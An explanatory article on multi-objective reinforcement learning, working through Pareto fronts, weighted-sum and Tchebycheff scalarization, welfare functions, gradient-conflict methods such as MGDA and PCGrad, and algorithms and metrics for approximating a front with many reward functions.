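# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with very many reward functions: approximating the Pareto front, and where it stops scaling

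## What does it mean to learn from many reward functions at once?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Most of the theory assumes a single reward function. Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores the same behaviour with several reward functions, or objectives, which usually conflict. In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operator wants to produce energy, supply farmers with water and avoid floods, but storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood. Similarly, planning a journey involves trade-offs between time, cost, comfort and reliability, and running a wind farm involves balancing power against wear on the turbines.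 These problems each have a handful of objectives. A few research groups have also posed problems with a hundred or a thousand, and it is much less clear which of the field's methods still work there.

### Decision processes and value vectors

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and action. For the reservoir, a state might be the water level and the season, and an action might be a setting of the dam gates. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

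A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 make a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The return can vary by chance from run to run, so the value of a policy is its expected return.

The multi-objective version changes one thing: each step yields n rewards instead of one. States, actions and transitions stay as they were. A policy π then has a value vector, $(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi))$, whose i-th entry is the expected return under reward function i:

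$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{i,t} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

If each policy has a single score, we can rank all policies from worst to best, so "the optimal policy" has a clear meaning. With n scores per policy, the term often has no clear meaning, because one policy can do better than another on energy but worse on floods.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and the weighted sum

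Suppose a self-driving car service has two passengers, one in a hurry and one who gets carsick easily, and each has a reward function. The service has four driving policies. The values below are invented, and the last three columns give weighted sums.

| Policy | Hurried passenger, V₁ | Carsick passenger, V₂ | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.4, 0.6) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
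| A (fast) | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| B (moderate) | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C (gentle) | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| D (hesitant) | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward function and better on at least one. B dominates D because both passengers prefer B. The policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C, make up the Pareto set, and their value vectors make up the Pareto front. The service can discard D without deciding how much weight to give each passenger, but it has to decide that to choose among A, B and C.

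A scalarization is a formula that turns a value vector into one number so that policies can be ranked. The simplest is the weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + \dots + w_nV_n$, where the weight vector w consists of n non-negative numbers that sum to one. With a weighted sum, policy A in the table is best when the hurried passenger's weight is above 4/9, C is best when it is below 2/7, B is best in between, and D is never best. Some other scalarizations lead to policies that no weighted sum would select.

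Real fronts usually have more than three points. If the car chooses between A and B by tossing a coin at the start of each trip, its expected values are (9.5, 5), which none of the four policies dominates. Biased coins give infinitely many other such points. Hayes and colleagues note that the front often contains infinitely many policies, especially when policies may be random. They add that a designer cannot always allow randomness, because patients, for example, would probably object to a treatment plan that picks their medicine at random.

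### One compromise, the whole front, or k policies

What counts as a solution depends on what the designer can deploy and on how much they know about preferences.

A designer who knows the right trade-off, and expects it to hold, needs only one compromise policy, but such knowledge is rarer than it sounds. Hayes and colleagues observe that an engineer who wants to double a plant's power output can't just double the reward for power, because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models. A user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that doesn't behave as they intended.

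That is the main reason for wanting the whole front, or a set of policies that approximates it. The decision maker can see the available trade-offs before choosing one, and can switch to another policy when priorities change without training a new one. An engineer who sets the weights in advance in effect makes the decision for someone else, and Hayes and colleagues think the engineer is the wrong person to make it when the decision is important.

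Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, pose a different problem. They have n users, each with a reward function of their own, and a policy cap: at most k policies may go into use, with k smaller than n. The designer has to find the policies and also an assignment, which matches each user to one of them. Once the policies are fixed the assignment is easy, since each user should simply get whichever policy is best by that user's own reward function. The assignment therefore turns into a maximum inside the formula, and what remains is a search over sets S of k policies:

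$$\max_{|S|=k}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\pi \in S} V_i(\pi)$$

This is the utilitarian objective, because it adds up everyone's value. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, consider the same quantity divided by n, with tasks in place of users. The egalitarian objective replaces the sum with a minimum, so that the worst-served user decides:

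$$\max_{|S|=k}\; \min_{1 \le i \le n}\; \max_{\pi \in S} V_i(\pi)$$

The two objectives can disagree even in the small table. If the car service may run only one policy, the utilitarian choice is A, with a total of 15 against 14 for B. The egalitarian choice is B, which leaves nobody below 7, while A leaves the carsick passenger at 3. If the service may run two policies, A and C are the best pair under both objectives, and B, the natural compromise, is left out. A policy's value therefore depends on the other policies the service runs, although its place on the Pareto front does not.

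In an example from Ge and colleagues, a robot has five tasks, which are to move at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. A policy succeeds on a task if its speed is within 1 of the target. With two policies (k = 2), the best total is four successes, from one policy at speed 11 and one at 21, which leaves the outlier task at 100 unsolved. The egalitarian objective does not help here, because covering all five tasks takes three policies. Every pair therefore has a minimum of zero, and all pairs tie.

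Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge that a sum can hide unfair outcomes, but they leave the egalitarian version aside. In *Few for Many*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) minimise the largest loss, though in general optimization rather than reinforcement learning. They measure each loss from the best level attainable on that objective, which matters when the objectives have different scales. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a family of welfare functions that runs from egalitarian (the minimum) to utilitarian (the sum), and look for small sets of policies that do nearly as well as possible under every function in the family.

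Both capped objectives assume that each user ends up with the policy in the set that is best for them. Ge and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for small sets, because a chatbot can show a few answers and let the user pick, and in control problems an expert can compare a new task with descriptions of the tasks on which each policy did well. This argument gets weaker as k grows, or when trying the wrong policy is dangerous.

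### Where hundreds of reward functions come from

The most direct source of many reward functions is a population of users. If each person's preferences count as a separate reward function, n is the size of the population. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a version of this for language models. Its method uses many annotators' comparisons between pairs of outcomes to fit one reward function per annotator, each a weighted combination of a few shared basis functions. In Kim and colleagues' description, users instead share one fixed list of reward functions and differ only in their weights. The same thousand people can therefore be described as a thousand reward functions or as a thousand weightings of three, and a method that fails on the first description may work well on the second.

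Families of related tasks can also supply many reward functions, as they do in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's largest experiments. In a small test, 25 users each want a resource from a different tile of a five-by-five grid, and the reward is higher the sooner the trip ends. In the larger tests, 100 or 1,000 users each want a simulated walking robot to move at a particular speed, drawn at random from a fixed range. The reward falls to zero once the robot's speed is off target by a twentieth of that range, so a robot that holds one speed earns a reward for only about a tenth of the users. These conflicts are real but of a special kind, because the reward functions differ only in their target speed, and those with neighbouring targets are nearly the same.

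The remaining source is long lists of criteria, though the published lists tend to be shorter. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis that used 17 objectives for the purchase of a single tank, and Kim and colleagues use 19 reward dimensions for language models. Longer lists may come from rubrics, in which a grader checks a model's answer against weighted criteria written for that prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A whole training set could contain a very large number of criteria, but *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that their number and meaning change from prompt to prompt, so conventional multi-objective methods do not apply directly.

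Criteria also fit the capped objective less well than users or tasks do. The sum of maxima makes sense when each reward function belongs to a user or task that can have its own policy. Two passengers can ride in cars with different policies, but a reservoir cannot follow one policy for the farmers and another for flood safety, because both criteria apply to the same water at the same time.

### Why anyone would cap the number of policies

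If every user could have a separate policy, the only difficulty would be running training n times. Ivanov and Ben-Porat argue that in high-stakes fields the obstacle is approval. In their scenario, a developer trains k policies in a simulator, and a regulator must assess them before users get access. Each extra policy makes the service more personal but gives the regulator more to review. Their examples are the artificial pancreas, which monitors blood glucose and doses insulin automatically, and self-driving cars, which must pass review even after millions of hours of test driving. They also give a commercial example, a fund provider that cannot build a separate fund for every investor.

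The record on insulin systems partly supports this. Insulet's SmartAdjust dosing software was already on the market for type 1 diabetes, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed it again before Insulet could offer it to adults with type 2, using data from 289 people who had used it for 13 weeks. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, covers a separate type 2 clearance for a competing system, twiist. Both cases show that the FDA reviews each product separately for each use. However, SmartAdjust took the lighter route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so approving one more policy may take less time than the years Ivanov and Ben-Porat have in mind.

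The iLet dosing software, which the FDA has also cleared, is a more awkward case for their argument. It learns over time how much insulin its user needs. In decision-process terms, it is one policy whose state includes what it has learned about the user, and one clearance covers all the resulting behaviour. Some personalisation therefore does not count towards the cap. But the software adapts to differences between bodies, which are differences in transition probabilities. Two patients who disagree about how much risk of low blood sugar to accept for tighter glucose control have different reward functions, and glucose readings alone would not show that.

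For language models, the pressure comes more from cost than from law. Kim and colleagues list the costs of training, storage, serving and operation, and add that every candidate may need human review or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

With a cap of k policies, one could approximate the Pareto front first and choose k policies from the result, instead of training k policies directly. Ivanov and Ben-Porat accept that this is technically possible, but they write that the methods that produce Pareto sets "only apply to problems with a few reward functions", whereas their own algorithms handle as many as a thousand. Their experiments compare those algorithms with a clustering method and with random assignment, but not with any method that approximates a front, so the claim was untested when they published it.

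## How can a single policy balance several objectives?

A policy is usually a neural network with many parameters. Each reward function has a gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that increases its expected return fastest. With n reward functions there are n gradients but only one set of parameters, so the gradients are combined into a single update as a weighted sum. The designer can fix the weights before training, a formula can adjust them according to how well the policy is doing on each objective, or the algorithm can recompute them at every step.

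### The weighted sum

The weighted sum is popular because it needs no new algorithm. Expected returns add up, so the weighted sum of n values equals the value under a single combined reward:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

An engineer can compute the combined reward at each step and pass it to any single-objective method. Training then needs only one gradient per update, whether there are 3 reward functions or 1,000.

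The standard objection to a weighted sum is that it can miss good compromises. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. A robot taxi starts in its home neighbourhood with time for three moves. Each move is either a ride within the current neighbourhood, worth 1 to that neighbourhood, or an empty trip to the one next door. The taxi can give three rides at home, two next door, or one in each, with value vectors of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). None of these plans dominates another. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, their weighted sums are 1.2, 1.2 and 1. Any other weights that add up to 1 raise one of the first two sums above 1.2 and leave the third at 1, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced plan.

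### When weighted sums are enough

The balanced plan is on the front only because the taxi has to commit to one plan. If it tosses a fair coin each day to choose between three rides at home and two next door, its average is (1.5, 1), which dominates (1, 1). The balanced plan is therefore not on the front when the taxi may randomise, so the weighted sum does not miss an optimal plan by excluding it.

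Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with finitely many states and actions, the value vectors attainable by stationary policies form a convex set. A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Convexity means that for any weighted average of two such policies' value vectors, there is a stationary policy that achieves it. Many researchers had assumed for over a decade that the set was irregular.

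A policy's value for each objective can be written as a sum over states and actions of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, times the reward for doing so. Blending the frequencies of two policies blends their value vectors in the same proportion, and some stationary policy always produces the blended frequencies, so the set of achievable value vectors is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that in problems with a fixed number of steps this set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every point on the Pareto front of such a set is optimal for some weight vector, so in principle a weighted sum can reach the whole front.

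The flat faces of the front cause trouble in practice. If the car service can randomise among A at (12, 3), B at (7, 7) and C at (2, 9), its front consists of the lines from A to B and from B to C. The best policy still switches directly from A to B as the hurried passenger's weight falls past 4/9. A, B and every mixture of the two tie only when the weight is exactly 4/9, and the algorithm may then return any of them. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weight vectors lead to corners in this way, although almost all points on the front lie between corners.

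To fix this, Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, the entropy of the action probabilities, to every reward. The bonus rounds off the flat faces, so each weight vector has one best value vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only a little. On four simulated robots, their method got higher returns and steadier results across random seeds than two earlier weighted-sum algorithms. Too large a bonus lowered final performance because it distorted the original problem. They kept the weights within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the tests don't cover preferences that strongly favor some objectives over others.

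If policies must be deterministic, for example because a hospital will not pick treatments at random, weighted sums again leave gaps in the Pareto front. Qiu and colleagues show that some Pareto optimal deterministic policies are not optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization can reach those policies too. It starts from the best value that any policy could achieve on each objective alone, $V_i^*$, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

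$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{1\le i\le n}\; w_i\left(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi)\right)$$

Here ι is a small positive constant. In the taxi example, the best values for the two objectives taken separately are 3 and 2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and ignoring ι, the largest weighted shortfall is 1.2 for either three rides at home or two rides next door, and 0.8 for the balanced plan, which is now the best choice because its shortfall is smallest.

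As the weights vary, the solutions include every Pareto optimal policy, deterministic or stochastic. They can also include policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal: no other policy is better on every objective, though one may be better on some and equal on the rest. If the solution for a weight vector is unique, it is Pareto optimal.

The weights also give finer control. The weighted shortfalls are normally equal at the solution, so an objective with half the weight of another has twice the shortfall. For the car service, weights of 8/13 and 5/13 select the even mixture of A and B, at (9.5, 5). A weighted sum cannot distinguish this mixture from its neighbours.

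The price is a harder optimization problem. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall supplies a gradient, and the direction jumps whenever another objective takes its place. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that for convex problems, getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with such a function and 1/ε with a smooth one. For ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 against 100, leaving constants aside. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

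$$\min_{\pi}\; \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right)$$

Every objective now contributes to the gradient, and its influence grows exponentially with its weighted shortfall. The formula behaves like the original maximum when μ is small and like a weighted sum when μ is large. The approximation error is at most μ log n for n objectives, so going from 3 objectives to 1,000 requires making μ only about six times smaller to keep the same guarantee. Lin and colleagues extend the formula to sets of solutions in *Few for Many*.

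Methods that cover more of the Pareto front in theory have not always produced better policies. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a ground robot to find objects, stay out of sight and explore, using eight weight vectors and five random seeds. They measured hypervolume, the volume of objective space dominated by the results and bounded by a fixed reference point. The weighted sum scored 0.199 and plain Tchebycheff scored 0.122. The smooth version's score rose from 0.125 at μ = 0.01 to its best, 0.200, at μ = 10, where it most resembled a weighted sum.

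### Welfare functions

When each reward function belongs to a person, welfare economics offers a middle way between the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian minimum. This is Nash welfare, the geometric mean $(V_1 V_2 \cdots V_n)^{1/n}$. For positive values, all three belong to one family, the p-means:

$$W_p(V) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The p-mean of the objectives' values is their average when p = 1, so it ranks policies in the same order as their sum. It approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. Lowering p gives more weight to the objectives with the lowest values.

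| Policy | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p → 0) | Minimum (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (12, 3) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 3 |
| B, at (7, 7) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| C, at (2, 9) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2 |

Nash welfare, like the minimum, ranks B higher here. It is useful when nobody knows how to compare the users' scales, because doubling all of one user's rewards doesn't change how it ranks the policies. The same change can reverse the ranking by average or by minimum.

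A stationary policy that maximises one of these welfare functions of its expected returns lies on the Pareto front (for the minimum, after breaking ties), so it also maximises some weighted sum of those returns. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, but a welfare function sets them during training. Nash welfare, for example, weights each user's gradient in proportion to $1/V_i$, so if one user's value is half another's, that user's gradient gets twice the weight.

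### Utility of the average or average of utilities

So far the formulas have applied to expected returns. A designer could instead apply the welfare function W to the returns of each episode, and average the results. If R is the vector of returns from one episode, the two criteria are

$$W\left(\mathbb{E}[R]\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[W(R)\right].$$

The welfare of the average return equals the average daily welfare if welfare is a weighted sum, but the two can be far apart for Nash welfare. The coin-tossing taxi has an average return of (1.5, 1), which has a Nash welfare of about 1.22. But each day one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the taxi's average daily Nash welfare is 0. The balanced plan, which no weighted sum selects, scores 1 on both measures. It is therefore worse than the coin-tossing taxi on the welfare of the average return but better on average daily welfare.

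The first criterion suits people who use a service often enough for good and bad results to average out, while the second suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

Computing utility per episode also makes planning harder, because the best action depends on the rewards already earned, which a stationary policy cannot take into account. Peng and colleagues consider a choice between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0), where utility is the product of the two total returns. If nothing has been earned yet, the first option is better, with a product of 1 against 0. If the second objective has already earned 10, the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

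Peng and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses actions based on the state, the rewards accumulated so far and the number of steps left. It rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid with one dimension per objective to keep the calculation finite. The guarantee of an efficient approximation assumes that n, the number of objectives, is a fixed constant. With ten levels per objective, the grid has 1,000 points for three objectives and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

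### Letting the algorithm choose the weights

A designer who cannot settle on weights can look for changes that help every objective. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) does this at each training step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $V_i$, the algorithm solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, g_i \right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1$$

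and moves the parameters along $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$. This is a quadratic programme, and its solution is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If that vector is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the gradients of its two objectives are (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain sum, (1, 1), raises the first objective at a rate of 2 but doesn't raise the second. MGDA weights the gradients by 0.4 and 0.6, which gives the direction (0.2, 0.6) and raises both objectives at a rate of 0.4.

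If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every objective at once, and the policy is Pareto stationary. Pareto optimal policies are stationary, but so are some policies that are not Pareto optimal. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, aim for stationarity because finding even a weakly Pareto optimal policy is NP-hard in general. A stationary policy can also be unfair. If training reaches the fast policy A, MGDA stops there because every move towards B makes the hurried passenger worse off.

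MGDA needs more computation per step as n grows. Lin and colleagues note that it typically needs a separate backward pass through the network for each objective, and then must solve the quadratic programme. For a policy with a million parameters and 1,000 reward functions, the gradients alone contain a billion numbers per step.

Directions that improve every objective also become scarcer as objectives are added, because each new reward function can only rule directions out. For a policy with two parameters and gradients that point in random directions, the chance that any direction improves all n objectives is $n/2^{n-1}$, which is 75% for three objectives and about 2% for ten. In large networks, the gradients are often linearly independent when there are more parameters than objectives, and this guarantees that a common direction exists. But that direction may improve each objective very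 little. If n gradients of equal length are at right angles to one another, a step along the MGDA direction improves each objective only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as an equally long step along its own gradient. For 1,000 objectives that is about 3%, even though the gradients don't conflict, and noise in the estimated gradients could easily exceed that improvement.

Two later methods are less strict. *Conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines it, looks for the direction that is best for the worst-served objective, but only among directions close to the average gradient. *Projecting conflicting gradients* (PCGrad) compares gradients in pairs. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, and PCGrad then removes the conflicting part of one of them:

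$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

In the two-parameter example, this turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which no longer works against (2, 0).

Lin and colleagues cite several studies of deep multi-task learning in which many such methods did not clearly beat a well-tuned weighted sum, or even one with random weights.

### Gradient conflict in robot learning

Recent results from robotics are more encouraging. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) introduces GCR-PPO, a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. GCR-PPO estimates a separate value and gradient for each reward term, then applies PCGrad with a priority rule. If a task reward, such as moving forward, conflicts with a regulariser,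 such as a penalty on motor torque, GCR-PPO changes only the regulariser's gradient.

On 13 standard simulated tasks, GCR-PPO beat plain PPO in 10, with an average gain of 4.6%. Four of the gains and one loss were statistically significant. The gains were larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (a rank correlation of 0.74). Munn and colleagues also added style targets to two tasks. The average gain was 79.7% on humanoid running, with up to four targets, and 2.6% on throwing, with up to six.

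The comparison between GCR-PPO and plain PPO used total reward, which plain PPO is trained to maximise. The gains therefore suggest that conflict between objectives had kept PPO from earning as much reward as it could, but they don't show that GCR-PPO balances the objectives more fairly. Without the priority rule, the gain on running fell to 30.5% and the result on throwing became a 65% loss, although results on the standard tasks hardly changed. GCR-PPO worked best when the designers had already decided which objectives took priority.

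In the stealth task, too, most of the improvement seems to come from handling conflict between gradients. Murillo-González and colleagues combined smooth Tchebycheff scalarization with a separate value estimate for each objective, PCGrad, and a rule that raises μ when gradients conflict. The hypervolume was 0.291, compared with 0.200 for the best simpler method. Removing PCGrad lowered it to 0.187, but with the best fixed μ and everything else unchanged, it still reached 0.290.

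Conflict between objectives can also depend on what the robot is doing. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) froze a robot's policy at three stages of training, computed its balance and navigation gradients from the same data, and counted how often they conflicted at different angles of tilt. Based on the results, it gives navigation relatively more weight when the robot is nearly upright, which a single fixed weight vector cannot do.

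All these experiments had few objectives compared with the number a population of users would have. Handling conflicts slowed GCR-PPO's training iterations by up to 54%, and the number of pairs of reward terms to check grows quadratically, from 45 for ten terms to 499,500 for 1,000.

### How much data Tchebycheff methods need

Sample complexity measures how much experience an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best solution. For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Qiu and colleagues prove that their Tchebycheff algorithm needs on the order of

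$$\frac{n\,H^4 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. The factor n arises because the algorithm has to learn the best achievable value for each objective, and it explores separately for each one. Going from 3 to 1,000 reward functions therefore multiplies the bound by about 333, which is expensive but far from exponential.

A second version explores once without any weights, and can then use the same data to compute a policy for any number of weight vectors. Its bound on the number of exploration rounds depends on n only through logarithmic factors, but the dependence on H rises from H⁴ to H⁶. Both results cover stochastic policies in problems small enough to list every state. Qiu and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

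Hairi and colleagues combine Tchebycheff weights with MGDA and report a sample complexity of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, that does not depend on n, the number of reward functions. But their general bound contains the term $1/w_{\min}^2$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. The weights sum to one, so the smallest is at most 1/n and this term is at least n², or a million for 1,000 reward functions. They cancel the term by updating the MGDA weights in steps of size $w_{\min}^2/t^2$ at iteration t. With 1,000 reward functions, those steps add up to less than two millionths over all of training, so the MGDA weights would hardly move from their starting values and the method would be close to an ordinary weighted sum.

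The experiment used five reward signals from a video app. With no weight on dislikes, the method raised clicks by 4.0% and watch time by 7.0% but lowered comments by 4.1%, compared with a policy that imitated the app's existing recommendations.

### When no compromise works

All these methods pick a point from the set of attainable value vectors, and none can make that set larger. Suppose each of n users wants a different behaviour, worth 1 to that user and nothing to the others, and the robot can perform only one behaviour per episode. The n expected values then add up to at most 1 under any policy. The egalitarian solution is to choose among the behaviours uniformly at random, which gives each user an expected value of 1/n, or 0.001 with 1,000 users. The utilitarian objective gives this policy the same score as one that always serves the same user.

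A policy that aims for the average of several targets can miss all of them. In Ge and colleagues' example of a robot with five target speeds, the average target is 32.8. A robot moving at that speed fails every task, while the best speeds each succeed on two.

Munn and colleagues ran into the same problem in their humanoid tasks, where some targets, such as low energy use and a long stride, were incompatible. GCR-PPO still often beat PPO there, because it optimised the compatible targets and left the rest unmet. That is reasonable when the targets are matters of style, but if each one belonged to a different user, some users would get a robot that was useless to them.

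## How is a Pareto front approximated with a set of separate policies?

A single compromise policy gives one point on the front. To approximate the whole front, a designer can train many policies for different trade-offs and keep those that no other policy in the set dominates. Training takes a lot of computation, so the methods differ mainly in how they select the next policy to train.

### Sweeping over weight vectors

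The simplest method is to choose weight vectors on a grid and train one policy for each, using the weighted sum of the rewards. With two objectives and steps of 0.2, the grid has six vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

Hayes and colleagues point out that such a sweep may learn the same policy several times, and that it needs small steps to find every policy reliably. The car service with policies A at (12, 3), B at (7, 7) and C at (2, 9) shows both problems. With steps of 0.25, the five training runs produce A three times and C twice. They never produce B, which is best only when the hurried passenger's weight lies between 2/7 and 4/9. With steps of 0.1, the sweep finds B, but it takes eleven runs to produce three policies. Starting each run from a policy trained for similar weights reduces the computation per run, but the designer still has to guess the step size.

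A sweep can find at most a convex coverage set. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines this as a set that contains, for every weight vector, at least one policy with the highest possible weighted sum. For the car service, that set is A, B and C.

### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support, which Diederik Roijers and colleagues developed in the 2010s, chooses weights one step at a time instead of using a fixed grid. After each training run, it finds the weights at which a new policy could improve the set most, and trains a policy for those weights next.

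Let w be the hurried passenger's weight. The weighted sum is then 3 + 9w for A, 7 for B and 9 − 7w for C, so each policy's sum plots as a straight line against w. A corner weight is a value of w at which the best known policy changes. Between two neighbouring corners, one known policy is best throughout, and any new policy's lead over it changes linearly with w. A new policy that is ahead anywhere in that interval must therefore also be ahead at one of its ends, so the search only has to check corners. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) gives the general result for any number of objectives. The weight vectors for which a given value vector is optimal form a convex set, and it is enough to solve the weighted sum at the corners of these sets.

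The search begins at the two extreme weights, finding A at w = 1 and C at w = 0. Their lines cross at w = 3/8, where both score 6.375. We know from these runs that no policy gives the hurried passenger more than 12 or the carsick passenger more than 9, so an undiscovered policy could achieve at most (12, 9). That would score 10.125 at this corner, 3.75 more than A and C. Training at w = 3/8 produces B, which scores 7.

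The search now has two corners, at w = 4/9 and w = 2/7, and the best known score at each is 7. It also follows from the third run that no policy scores more than 7 at w = 3/8, which tightens the bounds. Under these bounds, a policy could still score at most 7.56 at 4/9, with value vector (12, 4), and at most 7.48 at 2/7, with a value vector of about (3.67, 9). The search tries 4/9 first because the possible improvement is larger there.

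| Run | Weight w | Largest possible improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unknown | A |
| 2 | 0 | unknown | C |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3.75 | B |
| 4 | 4/9 | 0.56 | nothing better than A and B |
| 5 | 2/7 | 0.48 | nothing better than B and C |

This takes five runs, the same number as the coarse sweep that missed B, and it ends with a proof that the set is complete for weighted sums. A designer could stop after the third run, knowing that further training would improve the weighted sum by at most 0.56 for any weights.

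Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* that GPI-LS, their successor to this method, always finishes. This is because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many corners, and the search never rechecks a corner. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) applies similar geometry to robot planning and adds weight vectors where an upper bound on the user's regret is largest.

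The guarantee depends on every run returning the best policy for its weights, which deep reinforcement learning does not ensure. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that if each solution is within a factor α of the optimum, a similar search over corners yields a set within a factor (1 + ε)α, where the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. With α = 1.1 and ε = 0.05, the factor is 1.155. But α is usually unknown for a neural network trained by trial and error, so the search serves as a rule of thumb for choosing weights, without proof that the resulting set is complete.

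### Scoring a set of policies

For most realistic problems nobody knows the true front, so researchers compare sets of policies by numerical measures. The three most common are hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity.

With the reference point at (0, 0), A, B and C dominate a region made up of three strips: one 2 wide and 9 high, one 5 wide and 7 high, and one 5 wide and 3 high. The hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of this region, is 18 + 35 + 15 = 68.

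Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of weight vectors, of the best weighted sum in the set S:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{\pi\in S}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i V_i(\pi)\right]$$

Sparsity measures the gaps between policies. For each objective i, it sorts the set's values into a list $v_{i,1}, v_{i,2}, \dots$ and squares the differences between neighbours:

$$\mathrm{Sp}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{|S|-1}\left(v_{i,j+1}-v_{i,j}\right)^2$$

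Lower sparsity is supposed to be better. The table scores four sets for the car service, with all values of w equally likely.

| Set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 68 | 8.67 | 35 |
| A, C | 48 | 8.63 | 136 |
| A, B, C and a policy at (9, 5) | 72 | 8.67 | 16.7 |
| B and a near copy at (6.9, 7.1) | 49.7 | 7.03 | 0.02 |

The measures rank sets of policies differently. The set of B and its near copy has by far the best sparsity and beats the set of A and C on hypervolume, although it offers the passengers almost no choice. Adding the policy at (9, 5) improves hypervolume and sparsity, but that policy is not the best choice under any weighted sum, so expected utility stays the same.

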